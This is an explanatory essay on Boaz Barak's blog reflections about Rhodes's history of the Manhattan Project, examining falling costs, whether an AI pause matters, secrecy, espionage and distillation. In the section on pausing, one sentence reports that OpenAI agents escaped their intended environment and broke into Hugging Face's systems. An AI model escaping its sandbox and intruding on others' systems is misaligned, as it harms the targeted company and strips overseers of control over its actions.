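# Boaz Barak on "The Making of the Atomic Bomb" and what it teaches about AI

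## The essay and the history behind it

*Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* is a short essay that the computer scientist Boaz Barak posted on the blog Windows on Theory on 16 August 2023. Barak had just read Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project, the secret US-led programme that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. He describes what struck him in the book and asks whether it holds lessons for artificial intelligence. He finds one similarity between AI and the bomb, which is that what is impossible today becomes inevitable as costs fall. He also finds two differences. AI has many uses while the bomb has one, and AI's powers are much harder to predict.

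Barak is a professor at Harvard. He became known for his work in cryptography and computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem needs, and has since turned to machine learning. He also works at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on safety and on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He did not work there when he wrote the essay. In his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) he dates his start at the company to January 2024, though he had already spoken at an OpenAI workshop on alignment in February 2023. Since autumn 2025 he has divided his time between Harvard and OpenAI, according to his home page. He blogs in a personal capacity, and his March 2026 post on mass surveillance for Windows on Theory (2026) began with a note that the opinions were his and did not represent OpenAI.

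Barak had already written about nuclear weapons in 2014, when he published a paper in *Nature* with Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston on how to verify warheads for arms control. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge protocol from cryptography so that an inspector could confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning anything about its design. The 2023 essay is much lighter. Barak calls it "quick thoughts" and says he finally got to the book on vacation.

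Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* came out in 1986, runs to nearly 900 pages and won the Pulitzer Prize. It starts with the physics of the early twentieth century and ends with the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a May 2023 interview, *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Rhodes that the book had become "a cult classic in AI", which Rhodes had not known. Patel explained that AI researchers recognised their own field in the early chapters, where a few physicists notice a hint in the laboratory and see how far it might lead. For the AI researchers, the hint was the scaling laws, which describe how models improve in a regular way as developers make them larger. Extending the curve led, on paper, to something like human intelligence. Two months later, Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that a generation of AI researchers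 treated the book like a Bible.

Historians also admired the book, but with reservations that matter to anyone drawing lessons from it. In a 1990 review, Barton Hacker complained that Rhodes gives many more pages to experiments than to the building of production plants, and pays little attention to institutions. Barak seems to have noticed the importance of production despite this bias, since he remarks on the factories first.

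His essay has two parts. The first lists observations on the book, each under its own heading: the size of the investment, the hurry, the government's trust in its scientists, the number of countries where physicists had the same idea, the long road from idea to weapon, the horror of the result, and the folly of going on to build something worse. On 25 August 2023, Barak added a passage on secrecy. The second part makes the three comparisons with AI, starting with the differences.

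### From fission to the hydrogen bomb

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann observed fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, in uranium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory within weeks. Splitting a single nucleus releases very little energy, so a weapon needs a chain reaction, in which the neutrons from each split nucleus split more than one other nucleus and the number of splits grows exponentially. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had conceived of such a reaction in 1933 and kept quiet about it. After the news of fission broke in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all saw the possibility independently within about a week, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022).

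In August 1939 Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt, in a letter Szilard had prepared, that a chain reaction in uranium now looked achievable. Szilard and his colleagues needed the president's help because the Army and Navy had shown little enthusiasm and offered no money, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Roosevelt's administration set up a committee that October, but very little happened. By Ord's account, the American effort spent three years, half the war, under a badly run committee with a total budget of $15 million. British scientists overtook it on theory and sent over a report, which the committee's head filed away without showing it to his own scientists. The matter came to light only when Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, visited.

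The serious work began in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project. It ended with the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. The Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested its own fission bomb in August 1949. In November 1952 the United States tested the first hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon that uses a fission bomb to set off the fusion of light atoms.

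It took six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a working bomb. Ord divides this time into half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment. The last three years cost more than a hundred times as much as the three before them.

### What the project cost

Barak calls the level of investment in the project "truly staggering." He says it cost $2 billion, almost 1 percent of GDP, and employed more than 100,000 people. He adds that when copper ran short, the Treasury lent the project 15,000 tons of silver for its electromagnetic separation plant, to be melted down and returned after the war.

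The dollar figure is a fair rounding. Ord, working from month-by-month accounts, arrives at $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, including $76 million for refitting bombers and training their crews. "Almost 1 percent" of GDP is roughly right if it means the programme's whole cost as a share of a single year's output, which Ord puts at about 0.75 percent. Annual spending was much lower, at about 0.4 percent of GDP in the peak year, 1944, and about a quarter of 1 percent on average over the three years of heavy spending. (Ord also writes, in an earlier passage, that the programme took a two-thousandth of GDP at its peak. That must be a slip, since by his own accounts 1944 alone accounted for 51 percent of the cost.) The Congressional Research Service (2009) also puts the peak year at 0.4 percent of GDP, and at 1 percent of federal spending.

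Whether that is staggering depends on the comparison. The Congressional Research Service finds that the Apollo programme reached the same 0.4 percent of GDP in its peak year and took more than twice as large a share of the federal budget as the Manhattan Project. The bomb was also cheap compared with the war as a whole. Ord estimates that it cost as much as nine days of American war spending, and the country spent three times as much on tanks. The American economy now produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so the same shares would come to roughly $120 billion in the peak year and $230 billion in total. Those are the sums to compare with the AI industry's spending on chips and data centres, though companies expect to earn their money back, whereas the wartime government was buying a weapon.

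Barak, if anything, understates the size of the workforce. Employment peaked in June 1944 at a little over 125,000, about one in every five hundred working Americans, not counting several thousand soldiers. Conditions were bad and people kept leaving, so around 500,000 people worked on the project in total. Very few of them were scientists. Ord quotes an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000, and all scientific work, theoretical and practical, made up only 8 percent of the cost.

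That last number could mislead, because scientists were cheap to pay but almost impossible to get more of, so the accounts understate how much depended on them. Ord separates the steps towards the bomb into those that needed "insight", where a few gifted people make sudden progress, and those that needed "grind", which money and ordinary labour can supply. Barak makes much the same point with a pun on "critical mass", the smallest amount of fissile material that sustains a chain reaction under given conditions. He thinks the project succeeded because it packed talented people densely enough to sustain a chain reaction of ideas.

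### Why it cost so much

Barak attributes the project's cost to the need for speed. The bomb had to be ready in time for use in the war, so the project pursued every approach whenever it had several to choose from, and it chose to save time rather than money.

Uranium enrichment is the clearest case. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that the Hiroshima bomb needed. The two are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them using the tiny difference in their weight. One method sends charged uranium particles through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more. Another, gaseous diffusion, pushes uranium in gas form through a porous barrier, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. A third spins the gas in a centrifuge. Engineers could also avoid enrichment by making plutonium in a reactor and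 separating it chemically.

In May 1942 nobody knew which of these would work on an industrial scale. F. G. Gosling writes in the Energy Department's official history that the responsible committee met on 23 May, found no clear front-runner, and recommended developing all four as fast as possible, through pilot plants and into planning for full production. That autumn, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee considered relying only on the magnetic method, which Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley had pushed into the lead, but was talked out of it. The centrifuge ran into practical trouble and was dropped. OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office, records that Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for the other three on 28 December 1942.

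Ord's breakdown of the costs allows a rough test of Barak's claim. The gaseous diffusion plant took 26 percent of the money and the electromagnetic plant 24 percent, so a correct early choice between the two might have saved about a quarter. If planners had known that the plutonium bomb would succeed, they could have skipped enrichment and saved most of the money spent at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site of the enrichment plants. Oak Ridge accounted for 60 percent of the total. Duplication therefore explains between a quarter and rather more than half of the bill, depending on what the planners are assumed to have known. They could not have known that the plutonium bomb would work, because it needed a detonation method so difficult that Ord doubts it would have been ready in time without three particular experts. Pursuing both routes was insurance against one of them failing, and the first bombs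 of the two kinds were finished within three days of each other.

Haste also cost money in a way that Barak does not mention. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got the centrifuge to work with fairly minor changes and existing engineering techniques, and it was about fifty times more efficient than the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled too early on a basic design and only tinkered with it. If he is right, hurrying made the project more expensive both because it ran rival methods side by side and because it missed the best of them.

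Rhodes told Patel that fear of a German bomb had set the pace, and that without the war the weapon would probably still have been built, but more slowly. Barak also cites as evidence the many countries that later built bombs, or came close, at far lower cost. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those countries also knew from Hiroshima that a bomb could be built. Barak nevertheless draws from it a general rule that the cost of any given technological advance falls exponentially with time, and he applies this rule to AI.

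### An author who distrusts analogies

In June 2023, two months before the essay, Barak criticized this kind of reasoning at length in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*. He goes through the comparisons people were then making, including the parrot, the blurry JPEG, the management consultant, the genie and the alien species, and finds nearly all of them inadequate. He particularly objects to articles that argue AI is nothing new because it is just like some familiar thing, or that it is certain to have some effect because it is just like something else that had that effect.

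Barak discusses the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors had used for language models. These models learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of one) in existing text. Barak grants that the phrase is literally true as a description of this training, but his comparison of two versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, shows that it is useless for predicting what a model can do. By his calculation, the larger version was only slightly better at guessing the next token, with a probability of about 17.7 percent against 14 percent for the smaller. Yet its accuracy on three-digit subtraction was 94.2 percent, compared with 9.2 percent for the smaller version.

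Barak accepts metaphors for AI and has coined some himself, but he wants them kept narrow. He concludes that the best anyone can say is probably that "This aspect of AI is like X". Ord had been similarly careful with the bomb analogy the year before. He offered the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and warned that the new technologies are not weapons and that the world was not on the brink of total war.

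The August essay mostly keeps to the June rule. Barak considers three aspects of AI separately and decides that the bomb is a poor guide to two of them. On the third he is bolder, and infers from a single shared feature, the falling cost of an advance, that pauses or delays of any type in AI development will probably make no difference in the long term.

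## Why Barak thinks the impossible becomes inevitable, and what that means for a pause

In his essay on Windows on Theory, Barak connects his rule of exponentially falling costs with Bill Gates's remark that people expect too much of technology over two years and too little over ten. A company or country can build a technology once the cost falls below what it is able and willing to spend. As the cost keeps falling, more of them reach that point. A pause that holds back the first mover therefore makes little difference in the long run, and may only mean that several parties get there together.

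### How much of its lead a leader loses

Barak gives no formula, but the simplest version of his rule is

C(t) = C0 · 2^(-t/h)

where C0 is the cost today, t is the number of years from now and h is the number of years in which the cost halves. As an illustration, let C0 be $2 billion, roughly the price of the Manhattan Project, and let the cost halve every two years. A leader with $2 billion can build at once. A follower with $250 million, an eighth of that, has to wait for three halvings, or six years. In general the wait is h · log2(C0/B), where B is the follower's budget. The logarithm does most of the work in the argument. A follower with half as much money waits only two years longer, and one with a thousandth of the leader's budget still gets there in about twenty years.

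Suppose something delays the leader by D years. The follower's date doesn't change, so the lead shrinks from 6 years to 6 - D. If a pause binds everyone for eight years, both have the money on the day it ends and the lead is gone. Barak calls this an "overhang". Progress becomes possible during the delay, and several parties then achieve it at about the same time. He says it is hard to predict whether the resulting multipolar scenario, with no single leader, would be good or bad.

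The formula contains an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that t is calendar time. Costs fall at the same rate whatever the leader does. But if costs fall only because the leader is doing the work, a pause stops the clock for everyone. The follower's date then moves back by D years as well, and the lead survives intact. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Let s be the share of the cost decline that would go on without the leader. The lead after a pause is then 6 - sD, and the follower arrives in year 6 + (1 - s)D. For a pause of four years, with the same illustrative figures:

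| Case | Leader builds | Leader's cost | Follower builds | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Year 0 | $2 billion | Year 6 | 6 years |
| Pause, costs fall regardless (s = 1) | Year 4 | $0.5 billion | Year 6 | 2 years |
| Pause, half the decline continues (s = 0.5) | Year 4 | $1 billion | Year 8 | 4 years |
| Pause, only the leader cuts costs (s = 0) | Year 4 | $2 billion | Year 10 | 6 years |

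In every row both parties have the technology by year 10, and in that sense Barak can say that a pause makes no long-term difference. Most people who want a pause would not dispute this. They want the four years so that better safeguards are in place when the technology arrives, and we can't tell from the formula whether four years would be enough. Barak partly agrees with them in the same passage. He expects regulation to have little effect on what AI systems can eventually do, but he thinks the decisions of regulators and first movers can profoundly affect how things turn out.

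### Was the bomb inevitable?

Barak concludes that the atomic bomb "truly was inevitable." His best evidence is that once Hahn and Strassmann had observed fission, many scientists in Germany, France, Russia, Japan, Britain and the United States saw the possibility of a fission bomb. He had not known how many before reading Rhodes.

The idea of the bomb was probably inevitable, but only one of the six countries built one during the war. Barak's own epigraph shows the gap between having the idea and building the bomb. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov complained to Stalin that the main argument against uranium was that success would be too good to be true. Historians such as Alex Wellerstein stress how contingent the American crash programme was, and the years the United States lost to a badly run committee support their view. If Oliphant had not come over from Britain and asked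 what had happened to the report, serious work might have begun too late to produce a bomb during the war.

This objection is weaker than it first appears, because Barak agrees that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later. He thinks that several countries would then probably have built it at about the same time, so the bomb could still have been inevitable in the long run even though its date was not. The history does count against his formula's assumption that the follower's budget is fixed. Stalin had authorised a Soviet project in 1942, but by Barak's own account he massively increased its resources because of Hiroshima. In the illustration, a follower whose budget doubles from $250 million to $500 million arrives two years earlier. The American success therefore brought the Soviet bomb forward, and without it the Soviet bomb would have had to wait for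 more than cheaper technology.

(Barak also writes that the United States "drastically underestimated" how long the Soviet Union would need. He must mean the reverse, since the Soviet test in 1949 came years before most American officials expected it.)

Barak says the later programmes cost much less, and Britain's did. When Winston Churchill returned to office in October 1951, he found that the previous government had spent nearly £100 million on a bomb, which Britain tested a year later. That is around $300 million, or about a sixth of the American bill, before adjusting for inflation. The Soviet case looks different. In 1950 the CIA estimated that between 330,000 and 460,000 people were working on the Soviet project, most of them mining uranium, compared with the Manhattan Project's peak of about 125,000. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the American figure leaves out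 the foreign miners who dug much of the Manhattan Project's ore, but the size of the Soviet workforce still makes it hard to call the project cheap.

These countries also started with advantages the Americans had lacked. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and Soviet spies had sent home details from inside the project. Anyone could read the official technical history that the US government published in August 1945. Above all, everyone now knew that a bomb would work, and no longer had to pay for several methods in case most of them failed. All of these savings came from the leader's work, which puts them at the s = 0 end of the table. The best example at the other end is the centrifuge, which small teams got to work after the war, a saving that would probably have come without the leader's work.

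### Falling costs in AI

For AI, the fall in costs is much better documented. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. This estimate counts only better methods and excludes gains from cheaper chips. At this rate, the illustrative follower with an eighth of the leader's budget would wait two years instead of six. The price of using a finished model has fallen even faster. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reports that it fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024 for models at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. That is a halving roughly every three months, though some of the drop reflects price competition, and the figure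 covers the price of running a model rather than the cost of building one.

Followers have also stayed close. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average. Barak's rule alone can't explain so short a gap. If costs halve every eight months, a follower three months behind should need about three quarters of the leader's budget, and many of the companies that release open-weight models have had far less than that. Benchmarks may overstate these models' abilities. But the followers are surely also learning from the leaders, through published research and through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", according to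 the software developer Simon Willison. To the extent that followers depend on distillation, a pause by the leaders would slow them too.

The leading companies are close to one another as well. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials had found that it had capabilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. The two companies had reached much the same point within a short time of each other. Barak thought a delay might bring about a multipolar scenario, but it has arrived, at least among American companies, without anyone pausing development.

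### Is training wasteful?

Barak also gives a technical reason to expect training to need less computation. He calls the current method "brute force" because training a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on O(N) pieces of data takes O(N²) operations. O(N) means "growing at most in proportion to N".

A common rule of thumb from 2022 is to train a model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^23 operations in total. A model ten times larger needs ten times as much text and ten times as many operations per token, so the total is a hundred times larger.

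Barak thinks the second factor of ten is avoidable. If a model of size N can store an amount of information proportional to N, and it learns this from a number of tokens also proportional to N, each token contributes only a constant amount on average. He sees no reason why taking in a few bits should require work on every parameter.

This is a reason to look for a better method, but it doesn't show that one exists. A small amount of information can take a lot of computation to find. Modern cryptography, Barak's old field, depends on this, since a secret key may be only 128 bits long and still take longer than the age of the universe to guess. A model may have to use most of its parameters to find which few bits in a sentence are new to it.

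Since 2023 developers have moved part of the way in Barak's direction. Many large models now use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so training it took about one eighteenth of the operations that a conventional model of the same size would have needed on the same text. But the computation needed for training still grows with the square of the model's size unless the share of active parameters keeps shrinking as models grow. Developers have also found new uses for computation that Barak's formula does not cover, such as training by trial and error and letting models reason for longer before they answer.

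### Overhang in other technologies

If delays only stored up progress for later, the history of technology should contain cases in which a field stalled for some outside reason and then jumped back to its old trend. Jeffrey Heninger looked for such cases in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a December 2023 study for AI Impacts, and found no good example. He checked several hundred graphs of technological progress from a database with 135 entries and a set of 21 case studies, and also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

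The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engines kept improving during the pause, and once private individuals could buy jet engines, the record rose very quickly for two years. It never quite returned to the old trend, and then it stalled again. Optical cables did recover fully after a pause, but that pause came from a technical difficulty within the field, so it is no guide to what happens after a ban. Later, in a discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* on the forum LessWrong, Heninger granted that something similar might have happened to the US Navy between the world wars, but he saw nothing like it in the other great powers' navies and did not change his conclusion.

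He suggests several explanations. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the field is still more tightly regulated than it was before. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, and the people are slow to return. The most important explanation here is that a paused industry stops buying its inputs. Jet engines improved without very fast cars, which make up almost none of their market, but AI is one of the main markets for the chips it runs on. If a pause cut demand for those chips, they would improve more slowly, and AI developers would have less new progress to draw on when the pause ended.

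Heninger was testing for a burst of rapid growth, which is only part of what Barak means by overhang. Several parties could still arrive together without such a burst. The search covered hundreds of graphs, but so few of them contain a pause imposed from outside that it is less thorough than it sounds. Companies and governments would also have strong reasons to resume AI development quickly, whereas nobody had much reason to rush back to the land speed record. Still, the finding counts against Barak's claim about the long term. If technologies do not usually catch up after an interruption, a pause would cause a lasting delay, which is more or less what its supporters hope for.

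### What Barak has said about pausing since

By early 2026 Barak was making a different case against a pause. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) he wrote that the worst news in AI safety was that society was not ready for AI and showed no signs of getting ready. He called this "perhaps the best argument for an 'AI pause'", but did not think a pause was "feasible or practical", and doubted that governments would use the time wisely. These are practical objections, and he would not need them if he thought a delay could make no difference.

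In July 2026 he discussed the question at more length in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on how the arrival of AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) might go badly. He points out that "pausing AI" could mean stopping the training of new and larger models, improvements to existing ones, all AI research, only the research that makes models more capable, the spread of AI to new uses, or even the use of existing models.

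Barak is most persuaded by the argument that a pause would let safety research catch up. He is less persuaded that it would give society time to adapt, because governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and AI may turn out to be more like climate change. A pause might also ease the race between companies, or it might intensify it. If companies could not train new models but could still sell existing ones, they might compete even harder for customers before the pause ended.

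He also worries that a pause would be hard to verify. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and a developer might disguise training a model as running one. Inspections intrusive enough to prevent this could concentrate power. He still wants research on how to verify a pause, and writes that a verified one "should certainly be one of the policy options we consider." He was pleasantly surprised by *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, because it combined control over AI with open research and wide access.

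One of Barak's objections conflicts with his 2023 essay, where he wrote that a delay would let others catch up with the leader. He now warns that a pause might prevent others from catching up and so entrench the leading companies, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the existing nuclear powers. He does not remark on the change. Both effects are possible, and his list of meanings helps to show when each would occur. If governments stopped only work at the frontier, followers could continue up to the limit and narrow the gap. If they stopped all training, followers would stay where they were, and the leaders would keep their models and customers.

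He still believes that capabilities spread. In the same essay he argues that, because open-source models are steadily advancing, developers will not always be able to keep dangerous biological knowledge from people who want it. He sees making models refuse to share it as a way to "buy time" for better defences, such as early detection of viruses and faster vaccines. He had made the same falling-cost argument in 2023, but then he concluded that delay was unlikely to matter much, whereas in 2026 he concluded that people should use the delay well.

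On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research. They wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time" but lacked the tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Next Web reported 1,134 signatories on the first day in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later gave a total of 1,324. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

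The signers did not ask for a pause, or even for a slowdown now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), thinks this is why so many could agree on the letter. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thinks the companies must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI may well wipe out humanity, complained that the letter was too soft.

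The case for acting together is that a company three months ahead loses its whole lead if it stops alone for three months. This is why no single lab can risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies can still stop some of their work for a time. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development that summer after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

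Barak's name is nineteenth in the copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), made on the day of publication. None of the 70 public comments on that copy is his, so his reasons have to be inferred from what he had written elsewhere. His signature is consistent with his July essay, in which he asked for research on verification. Signing does not commit him to thinking that a pause is practical or wise. It is harder to reconcile his signature with his 2023 view that pauses or delays of any type were unlikely to matter in the long term, since there would then be little point in building the tools for one.

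## Secrecy, scientists' advice and the arms race

Barak's argument about delay depends on how quickly others can learn what the leader knows. In a passage on secrecy that he added to his Windows on Theory essay, he argues that the Manhattan Project was hidden from the public but not from America's adversaries, and that keeping its existence secret did nothing to prevent an arms race. He thinks this secrecy probably sped up the race after the war.

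### What rivals knew

American physicists stopped publishing on fission, and their colleagues abroad noticed. According to Ord, the Soviets noticed in 1940. The best-known case came in early 1942, when Georgi Flerov, then an air force lieutenant, searched foreign journals for reactions to a discovery of his own. He found that the leading physicists in the field were no longer publishing in them, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

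The Soviet Union also had spies. In autumn 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the British report that the head of the American committee had filed away, so Moscow had its contents about as early as American scientists did. The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who joined the British programme in 1941 and worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946. Security officers there tapped telephones and read letters but did not catch a single spy, according to Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*

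Soviet leaders did not act on most of this. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains why in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). When the British findings arrived, the German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that such good information was a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after hearing about German work. Soviet leaders still felt no urgency on the eve of the Trinity test, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's (1995) summary of Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb*. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed at most about a thousand people.

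Barak says that physicists in Germany and Japan also deduced the existence of a major American project. This overstates what the Germans knew. Their scientists had only hints, and Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima. Ord thinks that good information about the American programme in 1942 would very likely have led Germany to expand its own work, which it scaled back that year. If he is right, secrecy helped prevent that expansion, though it failed to keep the project hidden from the Soviet Union, an American ally.

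### What the stolen details were worth

Barak distinguishes technical details from the fact that a project existed. He names two details that helped the Soviets. One is reactor poisoning, in which xenon-135, a fission product, absorbs neutrons and suppresses the chain reaction. The other is implosion, which uses explosives to compress plutonium fast enough that it does not fizzle. By Rhodes's estimates, Barak writes, such details probably saved the Soviet project two years.

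The number comes from Rhodes, but Barak seems to have attached it to the wrong secrets. According to Ord, Rhodes bases it mainly on the plutonium route. Soviet physicists learned from spies in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb, and without the spies they would have found out in August 1945. They learned how much reactor poisoning mattered from a sentence that the editors of the official American history included in the first release but cut from the second. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and could see what the Americans wanted to hide.

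The Soviets did learn about implosion from the spies. Fuchs supplied a detailed description, and the first Soviet bomb followed the American design. Yulii Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that they copied it because they were under pressure to work quickly.

Ord gives the usual estimate that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years. The lower end may be safer, because the Soviets were also short of uranium and in August 1945 did not know where they would get enough. Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, said that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building the first reactor. Stolen drawings could not save time that the project would have spent waiting for ore. Even with the drawings, Kurchatov missed his original target of 1947 by two years.

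AI companies face a similar problem, though rivals can sometimes learn from their models without spying. In September 2026, The Next Web reported, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which requires only the outputs a developer already sells. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

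Russians have had much the same argument about their bomb. In *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, Holloway describes a bitter dispute in the 1990s over whether scientists or intelligence officers deserved the credit. He thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly, and that their ability made the intelligence useful. The same may well be true of the Chinese developers.

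Even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos leaked its key ideas within two months to two years. Ord concludes that an AI developer cannot plan to reach powerful AI first and then use its lead to make the system safe, so safety research has to go on during development.

### The graphite measurements

Secrecy may have been most effective in the case of graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water, to slow neutrons so that they split more nuclei. Fermi found that graphite was suitable, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists also tested graphite but wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, perhaps because their samples were impure, and turned to heavy water. Their main supply came from a single plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged, and they never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

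In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how the United States might legally restrict AI research, Mark and Scher (2025) quote a history from Oak Ridge by Arvin Quist, who thought the German effort might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American results. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published accurate measurements for graphite in a prominent American journal in 1940 and the Germans appear not to have noticed. But a paper by Fermi, who had just won the Nobel Prize, would have been harder to miss.

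Szilard also asked Louis Turner, another physicist, to hold back a letter about making plutonium for a bomb. The Germans worked out the idea themselves two months later, in July 1940, but the Soviets did not learn of it until their spies told them in 1943.

These cases support a narrow kind of secrecy, which Barak's distinction between general facts and details allows. Everyone in the field knew that a reactor might be possible, but the Germans had one number wrong and saw no reason to measure it again.

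Anthropic and OpenAI drew a similar line between disclosure and secrecy in their joint statement of 5 December 2026. They announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms and are withholding the methods. The announcement still revealed that such weaknesses can be found, as Hiroshima revealed that a bomb was feasible, which Ord counts among the most important secrets of the war. The two companies found the weaknesses separately, so a third developer with a comparable model could probably find them too, and now has a reason to look. But the methods need to stay secret only until people have replaced the vulnerable systems.

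### Was Bohr right?

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted countries to share general information about atomic research, and wanted the bomb kept as a last resort. Barak writes that Bohr and the scientists who agreed with him "were right on both counts."

Bohr proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, and making it a partner in controlling the weapon. According to Ord, Bohr won over Roosevelt in 1944, but Churchill rejected the idea out of hand. Ord thinks in hindsight that telling the Soviets would have risked little, since they already had the secrets. He does not claim that the plan would have prevented the Cold War, or that it was clearly wise given what people knew then.

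Holloway agreed with Bohr when he started writing *Stalin and the Bomb* but had changed his mind by the end. He told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb in any case, and that neither Stalin nor Truman was likely to see the weapon as a common threat. He still wishes Truman had spoken plainly to Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, as Truman's advisers had recommended. Truman mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive force. Holloway thinks candour might have reduced the mistrust that followed, but admits that Stalin might have taken it as a threat.

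Barak has better evidence for his claim that the use of the bomb spurred the race. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made a laboratory project the Soviet state's highest priority. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people. Yet three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam recalled Stalin saying, before Hiroshima, that the work would have to speed up. News of a successful test would also have shown him that a bomb was possible. If the Americans had never used theirs, the Soviet project would probably have grown anyway, with less haste. The case for Bohr is therefore that he might have made the race slower and less hostile, but there is little reason to think he could have prevented it.

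### Trusted on the science, ignored on the policy

Barak is struck that the US government "fully trusted the scientists on the science." It approved the project based mainly on pen-and-paper calculations, before anyone had produced a chain reaction or shown that uranium-235 could be separated on a large scale. But it did not trust the scientists' politics, and spied on those it had put in charge.

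The American government came to trust its scientists only after years of neglect under the uranium committee, but then it trusted them to a remarkable degree. British scientists had estimated that a plant to make uranium for ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than forty times as much, and the government kept paying. Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, was much less trusting. When the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov showed him some plutonium, Beria asked how he could know what it was. Alexandrov told him to feel how warm it was, and Beria replied that someone could have heated it.

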